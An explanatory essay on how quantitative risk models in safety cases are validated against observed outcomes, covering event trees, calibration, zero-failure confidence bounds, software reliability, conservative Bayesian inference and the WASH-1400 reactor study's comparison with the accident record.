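# Validating hazard and risk models against observed outcomes in safety cases

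## Safety cases, risk models and what it means to validate them

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and chemical works write them, usually for a regulator who can forbid the activity, and companies that train the most capable AI models have begun to adopt the format. Many safety cases rely on a risk model, which describes how hazards (states of the system from which harm can follow) lead to harm. Analysts use the model to predict how likely and how severe that harm is. Validating the model means checking whether it describes the real world well enough for the decision it supports. This is difficult because engineers work to prevent the predicted events, which usually leaves few of them to compare with the predictions.

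### Claim, argument, evidence

Safety engineers commonly divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence; *MASSC Issue 3*, the British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, includes a worked example of this structure. The claim is what the operator wants the regulator to accept, such as that a gas plant is acceptably safe to run at a particular site within stated operating limits. The evidence might be leak records, valve tests, training logs and calculations. The argument connects the two. Valve tests support the claim only if someone explains which accident the valve prevents, how often the plant will need it, and why a test during a maintenance shutdown resembles a demand in an emergency. The Ministry of Defence definition in ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) covers a given application in a given environment, so a case for one platform does not carry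 over to an identical one in rougher water.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea of a safety case to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes how the legal duty developed in stages. A 1965 Act requires every nuclear plant to have a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to keep an adequate safety case. After Flixborough, where 28 people died, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set up an expert committee on major hazards. The committee's ideas influenced a European directive that followed the 1976 chemical disaster at Seveso in Italy, and from 1984 British manufacturers with major hazards on site had to write a safety report. Offshore operators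 had no similar duty before Piper Alpha.

A hydrocarbon leak on Piper Alpha exploded, and the fires spread until they burst high-pressure gas pipelines and much of the structure fell into the sea. Pape's *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* reports that 165 workers and two rescuers died, most of them by suffocation in the accommodation block. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990 and proposed that every operator produce a safety case, which HSE would have to accept before the installation could lawfully run. He asked specifically for numbers in one area. Operators were to use quantified risk assessment to show that the temporary refuge, where people gather during a fire, and the escape routes from it met a standard. HSE's first benchmark was that the refuge should fail less than once in 1,000 years. Failure meant that conditions inside became deadly before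 people had time to muster, decide what to do and get out, and operators had to allow at least an hour for this.

Pape, who headed safety analysis in HSE's offshore division, insisted that the purpose was to bring risk as low as was reasonably practicable, not to hit a target. The numbers were there to help operators do that. Even so, the operator's claim now included a frequency calculated with a model. Models also influenced platform design. Wilkinson describes an operator who moved the living quarters onto a separate structure, joined to the platform by a 70-metre bridge. The engineers based the bridge's length on the predicted consequences of a burst riser, the pipe that connects a platform to the seabed.

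### How a risk model yields a number

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) uses a risk model to produce numerical estimates of risk. The nuclear and space industries call it probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Its simplest tool is the event tree. The analyst starts with something going wrong and adds a fork for each safeguard or circumstance that affects the outcome.

An imaginary plant that handles flammable gas has 0.01 leaks per year, or one every hundred years on average. An isolation system should shut off the supply when a leak occurs, but it fails once in 100 demands. When it fails, the escaping gas ignites one time in 10.

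| Isolation | Ignition | Calculation | Frequency per plant-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not considered | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Fails | No | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| Fails | Yes | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The last row is the accident: one per 100,000 plant-years.

The "once in 100" for isolation may come from test records for the whole system. If there are none, the analyst can calculate it with a fault tree, which works in the other direction, from a failure back to its possible causes, and joins those causes with "or" and "and". Suppose isolation fails if the gas detector misses the leak (6 times in 1,000) or the valve sticks (4 times in 1,000). Because these probabilities are small, the analyst can add them to get very nearly 1 in 100. When causes are joined with "and", the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If a second complete isolation system with the same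 failure probability is installed beside the first, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000.

That last step holds only if the two systems fail independently. If one in ten of the first system's failures has a cause that also disables the second, such as a maintenance crew that skipped both, then both fail about once in 1,000 demands. The true accident frequency is then roughly ten times the calculated one, even if every component performs as its data sheet specifies. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) catalogues ways in which risk assessments go wrong, including false assumptions of independence. It rates omissions as even more serious, such as leaving out human error, software, organisational failures or whole causal pathways. The tree above has such an omission, since it treats every isolated leak as harmless, although gas can ignite before anyone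 isolates the leak.

Pape thought a company's own test and breakdown records were the most relevant source for a risk model's inputs, with industry averages as the fallback, though he conceded that a particular site may differ from the average. Human error is harder to account for. Hardware failure statistics already reflect ordinary slips by the people who maintained the hardware, but a rare and gross breach of the rules may not appear in the data.

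### Verification, validation and calibration

Verifying a model means checking that the analysts built what they intended, for example that the tree matches the design drawings and the software multiplies correctly. The leak model passes, since 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 is 0.00001. Validating it means checking it against the plant, including whether leaks really occur once in a hundred years and whether isolation fails once in a hundred demands when there is gas in the air. A model can pass every verification check and still be wrong about the plant. Regulators also use "verify" to mean inspecting an installation to see whether it matches its safety case. Wilkinson reports mismatches in both directions, with some well-run sites submitting poor cases and some poor sites submitting cases that made them look better than they were. Validation can be partial. Pape pointed out that records of offshore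 leaks could test the predicted leak frequency but nothing further along the tree, and he thought this was still worth doing.

Calibration is a narrower concept, meaning the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a company's isolation systems face 2,000 demands, a stated failure probability of 1 in 100 per demand implies about 20 failures, and 60 would show poor calibration. Modellers also use "calibrating" to mean adjusting a model's parameters until it fits the data. This does not test the model, because a model fitted to a record will naturally agree with that record.

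A risk model can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong for every plant. Suppose that half of 100 plants leak at a rate of 0.002 per year and the other half at 0.018. An analyst who assigns 0.01 to all of them will get the total right, at one leak a year across the group, but will overestimate the rate fivefold at the safer plants and underestimate it by nearly half at the others. That may be good enough for a company planning its repair budget. But a safety case for one of the worse plants would rely on a rate that is too low, even though the group's record seemed to confirm it.

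### Reliability and validity

Aven (2012), in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on quantitative risk assessment, treats the analysts, their experts and their methods together as a measuring instrument. Reliability is the instrument's consistency: different teams, or the same team on another day, get the same answer. Validity is its success at measuring what the analysts set out to measure. (Engineers also talk about the reliability of a valve, meaning the chance that it works, which is a separate matter.)

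Teams can agree and all be wrong. If five teams copy the same ignition probability from a handbook, and its data come from sites with fewer ignition sources than the plant being assessed, all five will underestimate the probability. Disagreement is more informative, because it shows that some estimates must be wrong. If one team puts the accident frequency at 1 in 100,000 plant-years and another at 1 in 1,000, at least one of them is off by a factor of ten or more. Teams assessing the same reference plants have differed by orders of magnitude. Rae and colleagues conclude that a method must be reliable to be precise and precise to be accurate, so studies of agreement can refute a claim of accuracy but never confirm it. Aven concluded that risk assessments are not in general reliable or valid, though under certain conditions they can be.

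Researchers also disagree about what the "right answer" would be. Aven and Heide (2009) argue in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis* that the meaning of validity depends on what kind of probability the analyst is using. Two of their meanings matter most here. In the first, an assessment is valid to the degree that its numbers agree with the true risk, which is a long-run frequency: the share of plant-years with an accident if identical plants could run forever under identical conditions. In the second, an assessment is valid if its probabilities faithfully express the assessor's uncertainty.

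*Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper by nine risk researchers, explains the second kind of probability with an urn. An assessor who gives ignition a probability of 0.1, given what they know, is as unsure of it as of drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. Someone with different knowledge may give 0.3, and both can be valid. This view is attractive when a plant is the only one of its kind, because there is no population of identical plants to count. The long-run frequency is then, in the paper's words, "a mind-constructed quantity", and the analyst may be unable to justify talking about the true risk.

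Goerlandt and Montewka (2015), in *A framework for risk analysis of maritime transportation systems*, could not test their model of oil spills from tanker collisions in the Gulf of Finland against the record, because the area had no reported accidental tanker spill between 1998 and 2014. They examined the model itself instead, for instance by checking whether laden tankers spilled more in it than empty ones. They found it hard to verify whether the probabilities expressed the assessors' real uncertainty, because some of the figures came from published work that did not record how they were derived. *On the validation of risk analysis* (Rosqvist, 2010), a reply to Aven and Heide, gives a central place to the expert's mental model, which suggests that a reviewer would have to examine the expert's reasoning as well as the resulting number.

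Candour also has limits as a standard, because an assessor can honestly report a belief that is wildly wrong. People who live beside the plant are exposed to the accidents whatever the assessor believed. Anyone who adopts the second meaning therefore gives up some assurance that the assessment matches the actual risk. Goerlandt and Montewka accept this loss. They decline to compare their result with a fixed limit on acceptable risk, partly because such limits presuppose a precision that the evidence may not support.

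### Three claims for quantitative risk assessment

Rae and colleagues took a more practical route. They collected real risk assessments, noted what people used them for, and worked back to what would have to be true for those uses to make sense. This gave them three claims, strongest first:

1. Accuracy: the figure for total risk is close enough to the truth to allow correct decisions.
2. Cost-effective usefulness: doing QRA improves safety measurably more than similar work without the numbers.
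3. Mere usefulness: QRA does some good, though nobody can say it does more than its unquantified rivals.

They call the first claim false, the second unsupported because nobody has tested it under controlled conditions, and the third plausible but a weak defence of such a laborious and expensive technique. Their evidence against the first claim is the disagreement between teams. This shows that nobody may presume a QRA to be accurate merely because it is a QRA, though a particular assessment could still be close to the truth. They also believe that QRA probably helps people to design safer systems. They note that George Apostolakis, in a well-known defence of QRA in 2004, chose not to defend the total figure and pointed to other benefits, such as ranking scenarios and exposing gaps in knowledge. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative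 risk analysis*, remark on how little academic work there is on the validity of a tool that several industries use widely.

How accurate a risk model needs to be depends on the decision. The leak model calculates accident frequency as *f* × *p* × *q*, where *f* is the leak frequency, *p* is the probability that isolation fails and *q* is the probability of ignition. An engineer can estimate the benefit of a better isolation system by comparing the values of *p* with and without it. Halving *p* halves the accident frequency, and errors in *f* and *q* cancel out of the ratio, provided the new system doesn't change *f* or *q*. The model can therefore still help the engineer choose the right system even if its estimate of the total accident frequency is badly wrong.

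Errors in an estimate do not cancel when the estimate is compared with a fixed limit. Suppose the regulator allows one accident per 50,000 plant-years. The estimate of one per 100,000 is within the limit, but the plant is too only if the true frequency is no more than twice the estimate. If isolation fails once in 40 demands rather than once in 100, the plant has one accident per 40,000 plant-years and breaks the limit, even though the estimate is half the limit. Rae and colleagues give an example with a smaller margin. Analysts must show that an aircraft system has a dangerous fault less than once per million flight hours (1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour), and they estimate 8 × 10⁻⁷. An underestimate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a quarter of the estimate, uses up the whole margin.

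Neither kind of usefulness can replace accuracy here. The assessment may have taught the engineers a great deal and led them to reroute half the pipework, but the true accident frequency may still be above the limit. An operator can reduce the accuracy needed by using pessimistic inputs, as Pape hoped operators would wherever there was doubt, because a deliberate overestimate that falls below the limit is good enough. The operator must then show that it really is an overestimate, which is again a claim about how often accidents happen. A thin margin can also tempt people to adjust the assessment to meet the target, and Rae and colleagues list a result exactly on target as a sign of an invalid assessment.

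## Stating a risk claim so that it can be tested, and how much experience the test needs

If an operator claims that a plant will have at most one accident in 100,000 years, events could in principle prove the claim wrong. In practice, the claim may be worded so loosely that no record would contradict it, or accidents may be so rare that none is recorded whether the claim is true or false. Careful wording solves the first problem, but the second is harder to overcome. A short calculation shows how much experience a test would need.

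### Settling the terms before counting

The analyst first defines the event. At a gas plant, "leak" could mean any smell of gas or only a release above one kilogram, and the two counts might differ severalfold. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study of how far autonomous cars must drive to demonstrate their safety, mentions that Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles up to 2015. Seven of these were too minor to require a report to the Department of Motor Vehicles, so a prediction about "crashes" could be tested against a count of either 11 or 4.

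Exposure, the amount of operation in which the event could have occurred, needs the same care. Plant-years suit leaks, which can happen on any day. The isolation system can fail to shut off a leak only when there is one, so its exposure is the number of demands. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour for aircraft flight-control failures, which are most likely at take-off and landing. The analyst also chooses the start and end dates. Starting just after the last bad leak can make plants look safe, while stopping as soon as one occurs can make the same plants look dangerous.

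Next, the analyst writes down the prediction before looking at the record. It has to be narrow enough that the record could contradict it. If a company predicts 0.01 leaks per plant-year "to within a factor of ten", the expected number over 500 plant-years could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50, and hardly any plausible record would contradict that. The analyst also decides in advance which results would count against the prediction, because someone who predicted five leaks will tend to see eleven as bad luck.

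The logbook used to check a prediction may be incomplete. If operators record only two leaks in three, 15 real leaks become ten. Kalra and Paddock give American drivers' records as 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but estimates that allow for under-reporting are 103 and 382. A test fleet that logs every scrape would therefore look twice as bad against the reported crash rate as against the estimated one. Under-reporting matters less when the prediction came from equally incomplete logs, since the predicted and observed rates are then too low by the same factor. It still matters if the analyst uses that leak rate to calculate accidents, because unreported leaks can also ignite.

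Old experience may also describe a system that no longer exists. If the company replaced its pipework after year five, only the last five years test the new pipework. Software engineers face this problem after every repair. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that apparently the only way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing it fail. Old experience can also stop applying when a system moves to a new setting. Engineers call a system "proven in use" when they rely on its past record. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) treats this as one of several labels that need a formal argument behind them. After an accident, the operator may repair the cause and say that the accident no longer counts. That may be fair, but the quiet years before the accident also belong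 to the unrepaired plant, so they no longer count either.

### What 500 plant-years can test

The leak model from the previous section predicts 0.01 leaks per plant-year. A company with 50 such plants accumulates 500 plant-years of exposure in ten years.

| Event | Predicted rate per plant-year | Expected in 500 plant-years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.01 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Leak with failed isolation | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 95% |
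| Accident | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

If leaks occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the model correctly predicts an average of *m* leaks, the chance of exactly *k* is e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. With *m* = 5, the chance of ten or more leaks is about 3%, so a company that sets its threshold at ten will reject a correct prediction about one time in 30. If the true leak rate is double the prediction, the plants have only a 54% chance of reaching ten leaks, so the company will miss the error almost half the time. If the true rate is triple the prediction, the chance of reaching ten is 93%.

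If 15 leaks occurred, the analyst should reject the predicted rate, because the chance of 15 or more when the model predicts five is about 0.0002. The best estimate of the leak rate would then be 0.03, which triples the calculated accident frequency to three per 100,000 plant-years. The regulator in the earlier example allowed one per 50,000, or two per 100,000, so the plants would fail that limit even if every other number in the model were right.

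The figure of 0.0002 depends on the leaks being independent. Differences between plants don't affect it, because independent Poisson counts with different rates add up to another Poisson count. But the figure is too low if leaks occur in clusters. If a single batch of bad gaskets caused ten of the 15 leaks, the company has seen closer to six independent events than 15, and the evidence against the long-run rate is much weaker, though the company has also learned that the model has no branch for bad gaskets.

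Even if exactly five leaks occur, as predicted, the result is compatible at the usual 95% confidence level with any rate between about 0.003 and 0.023 per plant-year.

The company cannot test the other two rows of the table just by waiting. Suppose that isolation really fails once in 10 demands, ten times as often as the model predicts. The expected number of failures rises only to 0.5, which leaves a 61% chance of seeing none. If the accident frequency were a hundred times the calculated value, the company would also have a 61% chance of ten years without an accident.

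### When nothing has happened

A record with no events still puts an upper limit on the event rate. If the true rate is *r* per year, the Poisson probability of no events in *T* years is e⁻ʳᵀ. The 95% upper confidence limit is the rate at which this probability equals 0.05. Solving e⁻ʳᵀ = 0.05 gives *rT* = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so the limit is about 3/*T* per year.

For the company's 500 accident-free plant-years, the limit is 0.006 accidents per plant-year, or one in about 170 years. That is 600 times the calculated frequency of one in 100,000 years. To support the calculated frequency with this method, the 50 plants would have to run for 6,000 years without an accident.

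Supporting a claim of one accident per million years takes three million accident-free years. Rae and colleagues observe that forty accident-free years, the whole life of a plant, are "negligible evidence" for such a claim. By the formula, the chance of forty accident-free years is 99.996% if the claim is true and 96% at a plant with one accident per thousand years. The two plants' records will nearly always be identical, even though one plant is a thousand times riskier.

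The same calculation works with miles in place of years. Human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were no worse. This distance is 3 divided by the human fatality rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million failure-free miles would be sufficient, though a fleet may not be able to drive that far without a crash.

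The mileage needed also depends on the confidence level required. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the 275 million miles needed at 95% confidence to about 64 million. At 99%, it rises to about 420 million. One death during the test raises the 95% requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it lies below a limit, requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

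The "95% confidence" in the 3/*T* limit means that if the rate were any higher than the limit, a clean record would turn up less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that claim would need some view of how likely the various rates were before the test began.

Accidents are far more informative than their absence. Supporting a claim of one accident per 10,000 years takes a clean record of 30,000 years. But over 500 years the claim predicts only 0.05 accidents, and the chance of one or more is about 5%, so a single accident already casts doubt on the claim. The chance of two or more is about 0.1%. The long record of nuclear reactors and the short record of the Space Shuttle both include accidents, so the same arithmetic applies to them.

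The 5% needs some caution, though. If 20 industries each make a correct claim of this kind and each runs for 500 years, about one of them will have an accident, and people will investigate that one. An analyst who chose the industry or the start date because of the accident has broken the rule about settling the terms in advance, which makes the strength of the evidence hard to work out.

### Software and the billion-hour requirement

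Aviation requirements often limit a system to fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini defend this strictness by calculating that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Since the system is only one of many on board, passengers could reasonably want a limit at least this strict. However, it is difficult to show that software meets it.

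Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start and cause failures when particular combinations of inputs occur, so failures look random from outside even though the program is not. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to observe a failure in a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to one failure in ten billion hours. On average, it would take over a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with ten thousand copies, and a single failure would give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

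Some hoped that testers could establish a program's reliability faster by tracking how it improves. They run the program until it fails, repair the fault, run it again, and fit a "reliability growth model" to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed six bugs. The fitted curve implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement if the system handled ten inputs a second. Finding the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years. The shortest estimate for any of the six programs was 45,000 years, and all the estimates depend on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data.

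Testers first find the bugs that cause failures most often. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. This is the same independence assumption as for the two isolation systems, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible test could justify it at such low failure rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours but shared mistakes make two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint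 failure, and the tester might conclude that the versions were independent. The system would fail hundreds of times more often than independence implied. Where failures are frequent enough to study, the assumption has been a poor one. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicted.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception. A system that receives one input a day in service, but can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, could meet the same requirement after about 1.3 years of testing. They thought such cases were rare among real-time systems, partly because someone also has to check whether each answer is right. But the exception matters for emergency shutdown systems, which may receive only a few real demands in their working lives.

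Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. They show that if the assessor starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate, then after *t*₀ hours without failure the chance of surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). So after 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000, and the assessor can be 95% sure of surviving only about the next 53. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the software must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

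A stronger prior would help, but then most of the assurance would come from the prior. In one of their examples, an assessor who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median life is a million hours essentially has to believe that before testing starts. They also considered whether a good track record could justify such a belief. If a development method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, and the assessor had no prior knowledge of the method, the expected chance that the next product succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of falling short.

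Littlewood and Strigini argue that the makers of very reliable software would not know they had achieved that reliability until the product had been in use for a very long time. Neither paper says that such software cannot exist. Regulators have responded in different ways. The civil aircraft software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote relies on good development practice and sets no numerical requirement for software errors, because the available methods could not support one. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add other protection until that failure rate was good enough. The British rule seems to reflect more accurately what a test can show, but it is only possible where the plant can have a separate backup.

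### Combining a test record with prior confidence

For a shutdown system that has to meet a limit like the British one, testing and prior evidence together may be enough, but it is hard to decide how much the prior evidence is worth. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the fact that an expert can rarely be certain of a safety claim, and even a little doubt can matter more than the claim. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. There is a 1% chance that the engineer is wrong, and in the worst case the system would then fail on every demand. The chance of failure on the next demand could therefore be about 1 in 100, a thousand times the figure in the claim.

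In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than giving a probability to every possible failure rate as ordinary Bayesian inference requires. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the most pessimistic result that any of them gives after updating on the test results.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply the method to software that may have no dangerous faults at all. The assessor supplies one number, the prior probability *P* that the software is fault-free. They prove that the worst prior then puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate. Call it *x* per demand. If the software passes *n* independent demands, the chance that it fails on the next one is

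(1 − *P*) × *x* × (1 − *x*)ⁿ / [*P* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *x*)ⁿ].

The top line is the chance that the software is faulty, passes every test and then fails. The bottom line is the chance that it passes every test, whether or not it is faulty. The assessor doesn't know *x*, so the method uses the value that gives the worst result. With 90% prior confidence and 1,000 successful demands, the results are as follows.

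| Failure rate if faulty (*x*) | Chance that faulty software passes 1,000 demands | Chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.005 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.1 in 100,000 |

The tests would almost certainly have exposed a fault that causes frequent failures. A fault that causes very few would probably have gone undetected, but it is unlikely to cause a failure on the next demand. The worst case is in between, at a failure rate of roughly one divided by the number of tests, and it limits the chance of failure on the next demand to about 4 in 100,000. The system therefore meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, whatever the expert might have said about the faulty case.

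The aviation requirement still cannot practically be demonstrated before the system enters service. If each hour is treated as a demand, the same 90% confidence would need about 39 million failure-free hours to bring the worst case down to 10⁻⁹, or some 4,500 years for one copy. That is far less than three billion hours, and a large fleet could accumulate it in service, but the fleet would already be carrying passengers while the evidence was being collected.

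Predictions over long periods depend mainly on the prior confidence that the system is fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a fleet of cars that has used a safety system for a year without failure. With 90% prior confidence, the worst-case chance of another year without failure is above 95%, and with 50% it is above 80%. For longer periods, these figures fall towards 90% and 50%, because a year of driving cannot rule out a fault that takes decades to appear.

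Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a given claim, set of observations and statistical model. For example, a belief that faulty software always fails seems as pessimistic as possible before the test, but under that belief one successful demand proves the software fault-free. In their worked case, the prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction for the next demand also raises confidence that the software is fault-free from 90% to 96% after 1,000 successes. The 96% is not a conservative figure, because 1,000 successes are almost no evidence against a fault that causes a failure once in a billion demands.

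The calculation also assumes that the demands are independent. A thousand tests that exercise much the same part of the program provide less evidence than a thousand independent tests, and Salako and Muhammad report earlier results in which small departures from independence made a significant difference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes assessors who have weak prior evidence and allow that test results may be correlated. A long enough run of successes eventually reduces the confidence these assessors can conservatively claim, because they can interpret the run as evidence that the system is not quite good enough.

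An obvious objection is that the result depends heavily on the prior. An assessor with no prior evidence, using the (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) formula for the 1,000 demands, would put the chance of failure on the next one at about 1 in 1,000. Having 90% prior confidence makes that figure 25 times better without further testing. With 50% prior confidence the worst case is 28 in 100,000, and with 99% it is 0.4 in 100,000, so two assessors with the same test results can differ by a factor of 75. Strigini and Povyakalo themselves say that people judge probabilities well mainly where they make many predictions and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software experts seldom get that practice. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation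 were badly wrong.

Part of their reply is that every Bayesian assessment needs a prior, and this one requires the assessor to defend only one number instead of a whole distribution. Anyone who disputes the number can substitute another and see how the result changes. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest supporting the number with evidence from earlier products of the same process, or with the share of faults that a verification method has caught in the past. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, use the operating experience of previous similar systems to support it.

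I think the reply succeeds for modest claims and gets weaker as the claims grow.

Under the (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) formula, eight predecessors, all fault-free, would justify 90% confidence, but 99% confidence would require 98. Nobody can be certain that the predecessors were fault-free, only that they ran for a long time without a known failure. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid this problem by replacing a failure rate of exactly zero with one very close to zero. It is harder to decide whether the new product is similar enough to the old ones to be grouped with them, because Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

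## Comparing a whole risk model with the accident record

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400, predicted how often a nuclear reactor would melt its core. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. His team had to calculate the risk because commercial reactors of the kind they studied had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. Power reactors in the United States have since run for thousands of reactor-years and had one core-melt accident, so the record now offers some test of the prediction.

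The team used event trees to trace thousands of paths to an accident, and fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems along them would fail. The estimated frequencies of the paths that ended in a core melt added up to about one per 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years for the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980. The existing record was too short to check this estimate. Even if the true rate had been a hundred times higher, there would have been a 37% chance of 200 reactor-years without a core melt.

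When the team compared reactor accidents with fires, dam failures and other disasters, it put the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities at a factor of five in either direction. Applied to core melts, that factor gives a range from one per 100,000 reactor-years to one per 4,000.

### The Lewis review

The study was controversial, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven outside experts to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's core melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain its error bands were too narrow but could not say by how much.

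The reviewers had found mistakes in both directions and had no way to calculate their combined effect. Rasmussen's team had often used the cautious values that regulators prefer and had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant had done. Both choices made the estimate too high. In the other direction, the team had dealt inadequately with failures that share a cause. It had also concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the total, which the reviewers did not believe. Lewis agreed in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

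The reviewers nevertheless thought that the method was sound and that the Commission should use it more widely, for example to decide which safety problems deserved research. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the core melt probability was well below "the limit set by experience". This standard is demanding but reasonable, because an accident-free record already puts an upper limit on the rate without any model. A model's total adds assurance only if it justifies a lower figure.

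The Commission then withdrew its support for the study's numerical estimate of overall risk. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes the Commission as saying that it did not regard the estimate as reliable.

Reviewers on the industry side thought the estimate was, if anything, pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* found that it was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. A short paper in *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400* (1981), used operating experience to reach the same worst case of four. It considered American commercial reactors first, then all the world's reactors of the same water-cooled type, and then added the US Navy's. Each addition lengthens the record and tightens the limit, but submarine reactors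 are not much like the power stations that Rasmussen's team had analysed.

### Which accidents and which reactors

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of the core melted. It remains the only core damage accident in the American record that the Commission's staff use, which covers about 3,840 reactor-years. Rasmussen's study had calculated a rate of five accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, which implies 0.19 accidents over that time and a 17% chance of at least one. The record gives a best estimate of 26 per 100,000, but a single accident is too little evidence to reject the lower figure.

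The worldwide record is about four times as long. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, when three Japanese reactors melted down following a tsunami, several researchers divided the number of core damage accidents worldwide by the total reactor-years and obtained rates well above those in the industry's PRAs. George Apostolakis, then a member of the Commission, had earlier defended QRA in print, and he started a project to answer the critics. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), the resulting staff report, sets out what each researcher had counted. The first four rows below come from those counts, and the last is the American record.

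| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Accidents per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 158 |
| Any reactor ever connected to a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 76 |
| The same, without the doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 39 |
| Only accidents with the highest international severity rating | 4 | 14,500 | 28 |
| American water-cooled reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 26 |

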